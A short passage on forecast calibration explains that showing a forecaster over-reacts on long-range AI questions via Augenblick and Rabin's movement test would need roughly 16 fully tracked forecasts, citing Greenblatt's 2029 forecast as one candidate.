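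Showing that a particular forecaster over-reacts would take more data than anyone has published on long-range AI questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. A yes-or-no forecast that starts at 25% should add 0.1875 to total movement before it resolves, so the test needs about 16 such forecasts, each tracked from start to finish. It would need more if they all depended on how fast AI progresses. Greenblatt's forecast for 2029 could be one of them, since he has published three values for it and it resolves in just over two years.
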